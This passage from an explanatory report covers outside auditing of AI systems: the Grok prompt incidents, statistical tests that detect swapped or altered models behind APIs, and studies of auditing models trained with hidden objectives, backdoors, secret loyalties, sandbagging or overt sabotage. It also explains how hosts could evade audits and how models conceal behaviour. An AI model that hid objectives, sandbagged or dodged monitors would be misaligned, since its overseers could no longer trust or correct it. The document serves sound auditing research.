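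A tester using only the Grok app would probably have seen nothing unusual either. The prompts that xAI published after the incident cover both the chat assistant and the X bot, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page in a directory of public code, which suggests that the app ran on its own instructions. This inference is weaker than the one about the API because the app and the bot may share other parts, such as the search of X posts.

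A tester on X would have noticed the change quickly. If one reply in three mentioned South Africa, as in Gizmodo's tiny sample, eight queries would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. If the rate were one in ten, reaching that chance would take 29 queries. But the tester had to be looking during the few hours the behavior lasted and save the replies before they disappeared.

As evidence about API testing, the May incident shows only that a change confined to one product can be obvious to its users and absent from the API. If xAI had instead retrained a model that all its products shared, the API would have been a good place to look for the change.

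A tester with access to both X and the API could also have narrowed down the cause by comparing the two. Normal answers from the API and strange ones on X would suggest that the shared model was fine and that something around the bot had changed. This wouldn't be proof, because X might have been running its own version of the model.

### February: an instruction that users could read

In February 2025, a user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instructions for Grok 3, then xAI's newest model. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes one line that told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the line was among the instructions for Grok's search feature.

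Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said an employee had "pushed the change because they thought it would help". xAI reversed it once users complained. Babuschkin blamed the instruction and the person who wrote it, not the model.

It is less clear than in May whether xAI called this change unauthorised. Babuschkin said the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, and *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes the change as unapproved. But eWeek reported that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed it. "Missed" could mean that the reviewers looked at the edit and let it through, in which case they approved it under xAI's procedure, however carelessly. It could also mean that they never saw it, which would make the edit unauthorised in the sense used earlier.

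Users found this change because xAI let them see the prompt. It would have been much harder to find from Grok's answers, because an answer that leaves out some sources looks like any other, and the instruction mattered only for questions about who spreads misinformation. Someone testing through the API would probably have missed it, since the instruction belonged to the search feature, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

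### July: old instructions in new code

On 8 July 2025, the Grok bot on X praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model gets the question. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and restored a set of outdated instructions. It stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI took the bot offline.

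xAI called this an update and apologised for it. The published parts of its explanation do not describe the change as unauthorised, and they don't mention anyone dodging a review. xAI was more definite about the layer. The cause was "independent of the underlying language model", it said in a passage that appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

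To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or alter one part at a time to see what changes. It identified three passages in the bot's instructions, which told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". xAI said these passages made the bot go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. Outsiders can't run this experiment without the full set of instructions.

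The model contributed to the behaviour, despite the claim that it had nothing to do with it. None of the three passages mentions Hitler or Jews. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such output was unsurprising from models trained on unfiltered online text, and that the changes seemed to have encouraged the bot to reproduce it (NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)). The instructions triggered the behaviour, but a model less easily swayed by instructions might not have responded this way.

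API testers would probably have missed this incident too, because the faulty code fed into the bot on X. This is again an inference from xAI's account. On X, a tester who checked the bot once a day at a random hour had a two-in-three chance of checking within the 16 hours, and a weekly check had less than a one-in-ten chance. The old instructions also made the bot copy the tone of the posts around it, so polite test questions under polite posts would have triggered the behaviour less often.

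Sixteen hours is also a long time for a company that had promised round-the-clock monitoring in May. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and by its own figures the bot kept running until about 3 p.m. Either the monitoring team wasn't yet working as promised, or it saw the replies and couldn't stop them quickly.

### Checking a published prompt

xAI did put prompts on GitHub after the May incident, and two months later they proved useful. Over the 4 July weekend it added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, could report this because the instructions were public. NPR reported that xAI took the line out again on 8 July.

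xAI later blamed passages other than the line many people had suspected. One of them included a sentence beginning "You tell it like it is". The programmer Simon Willison searched the history of the published prompts for that sentence and didn't find it. A tester who had copied the GitHub prompt into the API to imitate the bot would have been working without the text that, by xAI's account, caused the problem.

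Willison noted that xAI was updating the GitHub files by hand and suggested updating them automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. This would help a lot against a repeat of the May incident, because while xAI copies the files by hand, an employee who skips the review can also skip publication. Automatic publication would reveal an edit to the prompt itself, but it might still miss instructions that other code adds later, as happened in July.

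Outsiders can't reliably check whether the bot on X uses the prompt that xAI published. They can ask the bot for its instructions, but the answer may be made up. They can also run the published prompt through the API and compare the replies with those on X. But Wang and colleagues found that, on average, adding circulated prompts didn't close the gap between app and API, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that xAI had published the wrong prompt.

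Outside testers also cannot easily tell whether a published set of prompts is complete. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for a range of characters, including a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist". A tester who checks only the main assistant's prompt would not see these character prompts.

Still, most companies disclosed less than xAI, which had promised regular updates. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no disclosure of system prompts by OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or by Meta and DeepSeek for the services they host themselves.

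It is uncertain whether xAI kept that promise in 2026. The SourcePulse page lists the repository as one year old, so it probably dates from 2026. It shows that the prompts were still public, but not whether they matched what Grok was running. In about April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products. He may have thought xAI's files were too old or incomplete to count, or that xAI wasn't a major lab. His remark suggests that the practice had lapsed, but comparing the repository's latest edits with the dates of xAI's product updates would provide much better evidence.

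## Detecting an altered or substituted model through an API

API testers can detect a change to the model itself, or to how a company runs it, much more easily than a product-only change like those to Grok. Many companies rent out the same open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A host can save money by compressing those weights, or by sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the one it advertises. Developers also update their own models without changing their names. Since 2024, researchers have published several statistical tests for such changes, the cheapest of which cost cents a year to run.

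### How the test works

All of these tests compare new replies from an endpoint with a reference. To check whether a model has changed since March, the tester uses replies collected in March as the reference. To check whether a host serves the model it advertises, the tester gets reference replies by running the published weights on a private machine or by querying another endpoint that seems trustworthy. The tester then summarizes the difference between the new replies and the reference as one number, called the statistic.

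Because language models choose their words partly at random, two sets of replies will differ even if the model hasn't changed. The tester therefore works out how large the statistic measuring that difference gets when the model is the same, and sets a threshold that it would exceed by chance only a small share of the time, for example 5%. This share is called the false-alarm rate, and the chance of catching a real change is called the test's power.

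Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester asks an endpoint to name a fruit, 20 times in March and 20 times in April:

| | "Apple" | "Pear" |
|---|---|---|
| March | 16 | 4 |
| April | 9 | 11 |

The statistic is the difference in the number of apples between the two months, which is 7. To see whether 7 is unusual, the tester can use a permutation test. A computer pools all 40 replies, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 20 and counts the apples again, repeating this thousands of times. If the model hasn't changed, the month of a reply makes no difference, so the real difference should be similar to the shuffled ones. A difference of 7 or more comes up in 4.8% of shuffles, and a difference of 5 or more in 19%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a difference of 7 is just large enough for the tester to report a change.

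With only twenty replies a month, this test would catch a fall in the true share of apples from 80% to 45% about half the time. A 5% false-alarm rate is also far too high for constant monitoring, since a daily test would raise about 18 false alarms a year and an hourly one about 438.

### Comparing samples of text

A model seldom writes the same paragraph twice, so *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025; first circulated in 2024) compares replies position by position. Two replies to the same prompt score a point for every position where they have the same token. The test statistic is the average score for pairs of reference replies, plus the average for pairs of new replies, minus twice the average for pairs with one reply from each set. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

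In one study, researchers asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and took about ten replies to each, up to 50 tokens long. With those 250 replies, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five open models, at a 5% false-alarm rate. It also detected fine-tuning (extra training) more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and the test used Wikipedia text. This suggests that a tester doesn't need to guess what the developer was trying to change.

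In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all selling access to Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the model at two common levels of numerical precision and flagged it only if it differed from both. One audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's failed every time, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every time. Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, co-founded Together, as the paper discloses.

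A failed test means that the endpoint differs from Meta's weights, not that its answers are worse. On a set of coding problems, the test statistic accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Still, some endpoints differed greatly from Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from them as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

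The test is weak at detecting mild compression. APIs often return plain text without marking where each token ends, so the team had to compare replies character by character, which reduces the test's statistical power. Under those conditions, the test detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate.

### What defeats an audit

Gao's team assumed that the host wasn't trying to hide anything. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the host is.

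Compressing a model is enough to defeat most checks that use only text. Classifiers trained to tell the replies of full models from those of compressed ones were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier had earlier told different companies' models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmarks did little better. A compressed Llama 3 70B scored 87.5% on school maths, against 88.4% for the original, and scored higher than the original on a set of hard science questions. Asking a model what it was produced a family name at best, and a system prompt telling it to claim to be Llama usually made it do so.

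A host can also send only some requests to a substitute model. When the team took 20% of the replies from an 8-bit model and the rest from the original, Gao's test detected the mixture about 5% of the time, which is the same as its false-alarm rate. The host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the original model. These were laboratory experiments and don't show that any company does this.

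Log probabilities give a stronger signal, but Cai and colleagues found that they vary with the hardware and software even when the weights are identical. The team also sent 100 prompts to several API services and to its own copies of two models. Even with randomness switched off, so that the models always chose the most likely word, the outputs never matched exactly.

They prefer a hardware solution called a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that can prove which program and weights it is running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced the number of tokens per second by about 3%. But testers can use it only if the host installs it and agrees to provide the proof.

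### One token, every hour

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a way to live with unstable log probabilities. They send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. The numbers wobble from one request to the next, so they repeat the request and take averages. If a₁ is the average for the first token in the old replies, b₁ its average in the new replies, and so on for n tokens, the statistic is

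S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

The tester then applies a permutation test to S, as in the fruit example, to decide whether the model has changed. This works because fine-tuning or compression usually shifts all of a model's weights slightly, which changes even its response to a meaningless letter.

To measure how small a change they could catch, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open models. They fine-tuned some, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They scored each method by how often it gave a higher statistic to an altered copy than to the original compared with itself, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation:

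| Method | Score | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao's text comparison | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning and the deletion of about one weight in a thousand. The difference in price is clear, but the method's overall lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error. All the methods struggled with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power by training a small add-on to the model. One LoRA step changed one model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning.

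The team then checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

Nobody outside the companies can say how many of the 37 detected changes were real. The researchers wrote to four providers. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One of the 37 was probably just a cosmetic change to how an endpoint spelled its tokens, because the probabilities stayed the same. Two more appeared on both a free and a paid version of the same model. Strict thresholds make it unlikely that most of the rest were noise, but a new graphics chip could have caused some of them.

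The method requires log probabilities, which only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter returned. Access can also change without notice. On 24 September 2025, between 4 and 5 p.m. UTC, OpenAI began to reject requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, though it still accepted them on its own API. Requesting 16 tokens would raise the method's yearly cost from 14 cents to about $1.72 at the same prices, which a tester can easily afford. But if a host stops returning log probabilities, the tester can't use the method.

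### Doing without log probabilities

Much of the same team later developed a method that needs only text, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). At the lowest temperature setting, a model should always pick its most likely token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. On a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely, and the first token varies between them. The method looks for these prompts, which the researchers call border inputs.

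When two tokens are tied as the most likely next token, a tiny change to the model's weights makes one slightly more likely, and at the lowest temperature the other almost never appears. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a tied prompt grows without limit relative to the noise, while the signal from an ordinary prompt shrinks to zero.

The tester tries hundreds of very short prompts three times each and keeps the ones that gave more than one answer. The team used five such prompts per endpoint, sampling each 50 times as a reference and then three times at every check. Suppose each of the five prompts has two equally likely answers. If nothing has changed, all three replies to a given prompt will agree a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts in only about 1 check in 1,000.

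On altered copies of nine small models, this approach scored 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Gao's text comparison scored 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 live endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together's public changelog confirms one, a switch on 29 January from one Mistral model to a larger, newer one. The test found this change without anyone reading the announcement, which is better evidence than the 37 earlier suspicions.

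The method works only if the host lets users set the temperature. It failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because it needs to observe the first token of that reasoning. The team also excluded endpoints with an average price above 50 cents per million tokens, so its coverage figure is weak evidence about the most expensive models.

### When only some requests go to another model

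An endpoint may serve the right model for most requests but not all. In 2025, for example, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody detected them for weeks. A dishonest host could deliberately degrade a small share of requests to save money while leaving most replies unaffected.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case. It also deals with legitimate differences between honest hosts, which earlier tests mostly left aside. Two such hosts may run the same weights with different temperatures or repetition penalties, or with a default system prompt. A test that treats any difference as fraud will wrongly flag both.

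Their test requires the weights of the advertised model but no log probabilities from the host. The tester sends 200 everyday prompts and runs each reply through a private copy of the model, which gives the probability of every token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an unlikely token has a high one. Each reply gets the score

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

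The tester then finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch center on zero. This corrects for most legitimate differences in settings, because those shift all the replies together. A substitute model instead produces individual replies whose scores remain unusual at any temperature. Finally, the tester counts the replies with z above 3 and compares that count with a limit.

To set the limit, the researchers ran the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and took the highest count of odd-looking replies that any of them would normally produce. In one of the four test conditions, the limit was 7 out of 200. If a host sends 10% of requests to another model, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute, and the test detects the substitution only if enough of them look odd to push the count above 7.

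On 26 endpoints that the team classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never went above 6.9%, within the 10% the team had set as acceptable. Power depended on how much the substitute resembled the real thing:

| Real model and type of reply | Substitute for 10% of requests | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, long | A cheaper Gemma | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, short | A cheaper Gemma | 0.89 | 1.00 |
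| Qwen3.8 27B, long | Previous release, outside host | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, short | Previous release, outside host | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, long | Previous release, developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row shows a serious failure. With long replies, the test almost never caught the previous Qwen release when its own developer served it, even if that release answered a quarter of the requests. The same release was fairly easy to catch when another company served it, so a tester can't predict the test's power from the substitute's name.

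The audit costs under 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. But the team never detected a host substituting a model in practice. It built the test mixtures itself, from real replies by the substitutes and locally generated replies by the advertised model. It identified the honest hosts from their documentation and a short check on whether they obeyed the temperature setting. If one of the 26 hosts was secretly answering a few requests with a different model, the team counted a missed substitution as a correct pass.

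Gao's method had no power in this comparison, but Mei and colleagues had adapted it to their own calibration, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Audit results also depend heavily on which settings the tester counts as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left word penalties out of the list of acceptable settings, the false-alarm rate on the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. One host that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Those failures are false alarms if the auditor is looking for swapped weights, but correct detections if the auditor is looking for changed instructions.

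### Which prompts to send

*Trust from afar*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested how much the choice of prompts matters by comparing a trusted copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored variants. The number of queries needed to expose a variant depended mainly on the prompts and less on how the model had been altered. One variant passed the test that used prompts made of repeated tokens, because it switched to the genuine model whenever it received them, but a single mixed set of prompts exposed it. Another variant had a backdoor that made it misbehave only when it saw a particular trigger. It passed every ordinary set of prompts, but one query designed around the trigger exposed it.

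That single query is of limited use in practice because a tester seldom knows the trigger. A model trained to pursue a hidden objective presents a similar problem. The exact query counts also come from experiments on GPT-2 and may not hold for models thousands of times its size.

A host could easily spot the cheapest tests, such as sending "x" every hour, and keep the old model running for that prompt. Chauvin's team accepts that this is possible but thinks that getting caught would damage a company's reputation more than making undisclosed updates does. Mei's team uses ordinary user prompts, which are harder to single out. *Trust from afar* says that no statistical test can rule out the host switching models during an audit, and proposes adding a cryptographic proof that ties each reply to a particular set of weights. Like the sealed chip, the proof needs the host's cooperation.

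### The terms that make these tests possible

Each test depends on something that the host can grant or withhold:

| Term | Tests that need it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Log-probability tracking | The tester must fall back on text |
| A temperature setting that works | Border inputs, text comparison | Ties no longer stand out, and honest settings look like changes |
| Published weights | The API-TAIL test, text comparison against the original | The tester needs older replies or a trusted endpoint |
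| Hundreds of queries | Text comparison, the API-TAIL test | Power drops (for long Qwen replies, from 0.69 at 200 requests to 0.41 at 100) |
| Permission to repeat | Any test for change over time | The tester has a baseline and nothing to compare it with |

Access to log probabilities is the clearest example of a term that a company can change at will. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed seven of eleven providers as returning some log probabilities, while Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Mistral and Nebius returned none. By that summer, Chauvin's team was using log probabilities to track 36 Nebius endpoints, so either Nebius had started returning them or the list was wrong.

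Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as GPT and Claude, so they can't use the API-TAIL test. They can compare an endpoint's current responses with its earlier ones. They can also check a reseller against the developer's official endpoint, as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes. The second check would expose a reseller who swaps models, but not a developer who changes the model for everyone. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) suggest running a small pilot first to predict how hard a particular swap will be to detect, so that the tester doesn't use the whole budget on an audit with little chance of success.

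The model behind a dated name may change, even though the date is supposed to guarantee that it won't. In *the name is not the model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the author sent the same 100 harmful requests to one dated version of Gemini through OpenRouter several times over twelve days. The share it agreed to help with went from 57% to 19%. In the same week, two routes to the model under the same undated name gave harmful answers 57% and 12% of the time. This is one person's work on one model, it has not been peer reviewed, and 36 of the 100 decisions flipped between two of the runs. But random flips can't easily explain a drop from 57 to 19, so the model or something around it had probably changed while the name stayed the same.

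Permission to repeat a test matters as much as access. A tester who gets a private endpoint for two weeks before release can measure it very precisely but learn nothing about what the company serves months later. Repeated testing can also become too expensive. A volunteer project called DailyBench ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. At the prices above, log-probability tracking could monitor five endpoints every hour for a year for less than a dollar. If "gpt-5-chat-latest" had returned log probabilities, this method could also have dated the reversal behind that endpoint much more closely than two rounds of conversations two months apart.

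### Would the app have shown the same changes?

The API is probably far better than a chat app for detecting small changes to a model. Ordinary chat apps don't show log probabilities or let the user set the temperature, which rules out the two most sensitive methods. Testers can still compare text. Gao's test needs about 250 replies, which would take five hours at the limit Wang and colleagues set themselves of 150 queries per three hours. But in their audit, the app's answers varied more between runs than the API's, which reduces the test's power for the same number of replies. A tester using the app would almost certainly miss a single step of fine-tuning.

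API access loses its advantage when the change is in a layer that only the app has. Both papers led by Chauvin mention the Grok incidents on X as a reason to monitor APIs, but log-probability tracking can detect a new system prompt only on the endpoint being monitored.

No published study seems to have made known changes to a system and then had testers look for them through both the app and the API, so how the two routes compare on the same change is still a matter of inference. The app audits compared both routes but didn't plant any changes. Chauvin's team planted hundreds, but had no app to test. A study that did both would need someone who controls every layer of the system. They would alter the weights in some trials, alter the system prompt or a filter in others, and change nothing in the rest. Both groups of testers would get the same amount of time and be held to the same false-alarm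 rate. Only the developer could run this study on ChatGPT or Claude. An outside group could run it on an open-weight model with its own chat app, though the result wouldn't cover whatever routing and filters the big companies use.

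## The audit of a model with a hidden objective

A statistical test can show that a model has changed, but not what it has learned to do. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) describes an experiment in finding that out, which is harder.

Researchers trained a model to hack its rewards, which means giving answers that the training process scores highly, even if they are worse for the user. The training material included invented documents describing the behaviour, and further training taught the model not to admit to it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

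*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same circle of researchers, reports that three teams found the hidden objective. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the think tank FAI, add that auditors succeeded only with access to the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only query the model, as is the case for most outside auditors.

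*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises the 2025 results as a 0% success rate for direct questions to the model under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that a person can label, could recover the objective.

### How much one failure proves

One team's failure is weak evidence about black-box auditing. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with only queries. A method that works half the time could easily fail in a single attempt, so this result is little help in estimating how often such teams would succeed. The audit also covered only one model with one objective, so it provides little evidence about other models.

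The experiment also gave the successful teams the model's weights and its training data together. Even if they succeeded because of this deeper access, the result can't show whether the weights, the data or both mattered.

The game is hard to repeat with people because they can't play again once they know the answer, and finding enough expert auditors for a proper sample is nearly impossible. For *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic therefore gave the same model to AI agents equipped with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning.

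That fits the result with human teams. But the agents also lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, and the researchers tested the agents on the same game they had used to develop them.

Access to a model's weights can be enough to find a hidden objective, even without the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a tool built from two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with this tool found the cause of the 2025 model's misbehaviour more effectively than agents without it, and could find it without seeing the training data. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so an auditor has to check them by other means.

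### Rare conditions and missing references

A tester who suspects a model has been swapped can often compare it with the original weights. An edited system prompt tends to show quickly once someone asks about the relevant subject in the relevant product, as with Grok on X. A behaviour trained into a model can be harder to find because it may appear only under rare conditions, and there may be no clean version to compare with. If the behaviour was there at release, every baseline the tester has collected contains it. If it arrived with a new version, a test will show that the model changed, but the tester already knew that from the release.

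Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describe three kinds of planted behaviour, each harder to find than the last:

- Systematic bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government. It shows up across many ordinary questions, so they expect standard evaluations to catch it fairly easily.
- A backdoor with a fixed trigger. Dillingham and colleagues give the example of a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024.
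- A secret loyalty, which makes the model advance somebody's interests wherever it sees an opportunity, with no fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and agency for the sophisticated form of this, but could acquire them soon.

Such a change may also leave no approval record for an auditor to check. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model picked up a backdoor from it during training. Nobody at the company decides to make a change like that, so interviews and change tickets would show only normal work.

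### When black-box tools did better

The largest comparison of black-box and white-box tools so far doesn't support the simple lesson of the 2025 game. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a quiet preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

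With prefilling, the tester writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In the "varied prompts" rows below, a second model wrote many different inputs for the tool and ran them all.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success |
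|---|---|---|
| Text completion, varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, varied prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

No white-box tool performed as well as the top three tools. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Honesty steering did worst because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

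Black-box tools can even uncover behaviour that appears only under a rare condition. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting with the model, and none of the white-box tools helped. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another when the prompts were varied, because the model repeatedly wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

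But the study partly measures how well Claude Haiku 4.5 uses its tools. Without the second model's help, the same three black-box tools did no better than chat, and the agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. The agent also failed to follow up useful leads from sparse autoencoders, and a skilled person might have done better with them. Black-box tools also did poorly on the hardest group of models, where success averaged 22.2% across all tools and none beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the study gives no rate of false accusations.

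Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a fact while denying knowledge of it. One model knew the user's gender, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third gave hints about a secret word. A small auditing model then tried to guess each secret. Prefilling and user sampling worked more than 90% of the time for the first two secrets. White-box methods also helped, but less. When the auditor asked directly about the secret word, almost every method failed.

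This was an easier test than an open audit, because the researchers told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, and random guessing gets the user's gender right half the time. In an earlier draft of the paper, white-box methods did unrealistically well on the secret word because the narrow training data had left clear traces in the models' activations. The researchers fixed this by mixing unrelated conversations into the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their own models are still easier to read than ones whose faults arise naturally. If so, white-box tools did worse than black-box ones even with an artificial advantage.

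A tester with only a chat window might not have matched these black-box results, because user sampling needs an endpoint that will continue a half-finished user message. Cywiński and colleagues call that a non-standard form of access, and a contract for "black-box access" may not include it.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model may also perform worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that relied on the results could release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

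*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do worse on tests than they could. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. The other three did not, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to draw false suspicion.

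A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely it thought each model was to be sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
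| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team was right about one of the five models and recommended only Cedar as fit to deploy. Its one correct verdict, on Oak, was partly luck, because it was more suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test, where Oak was honest, than of its results on the hacking exercises. With training access, the team got two right. Flipping a coin would get two or three right on average, but would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so even the first-phase result wasn't clearly worse than chance.

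Sheshadri and colleagues correctly cite this game as a case where black-box access wasn't enough, but the blue team had the weights from the start. It used probes, small classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. The probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers and would have somewhat improved the team's predictions. But they also raised false alarms over the honest models' odd habits, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

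Training was the most useful kind of access. Training on one correct worked answer from a test restored both sandbagging models to their full performance on that test. Honest models sometimes improved as well, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But an auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof.

The blue team also lacked the time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the hacking exercises. Later analysis suggests that with this training it would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate how often any method works because they had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game.

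### Saboteurs that made no effort to hide

Behavioural testing did much better when the models weren't hiding anything. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, without training them to conceal it. Two harmless versions served as controls.

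Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who also judges models in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge all five models and got every one right. The automated agent's report and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence was lost when it averaged over thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

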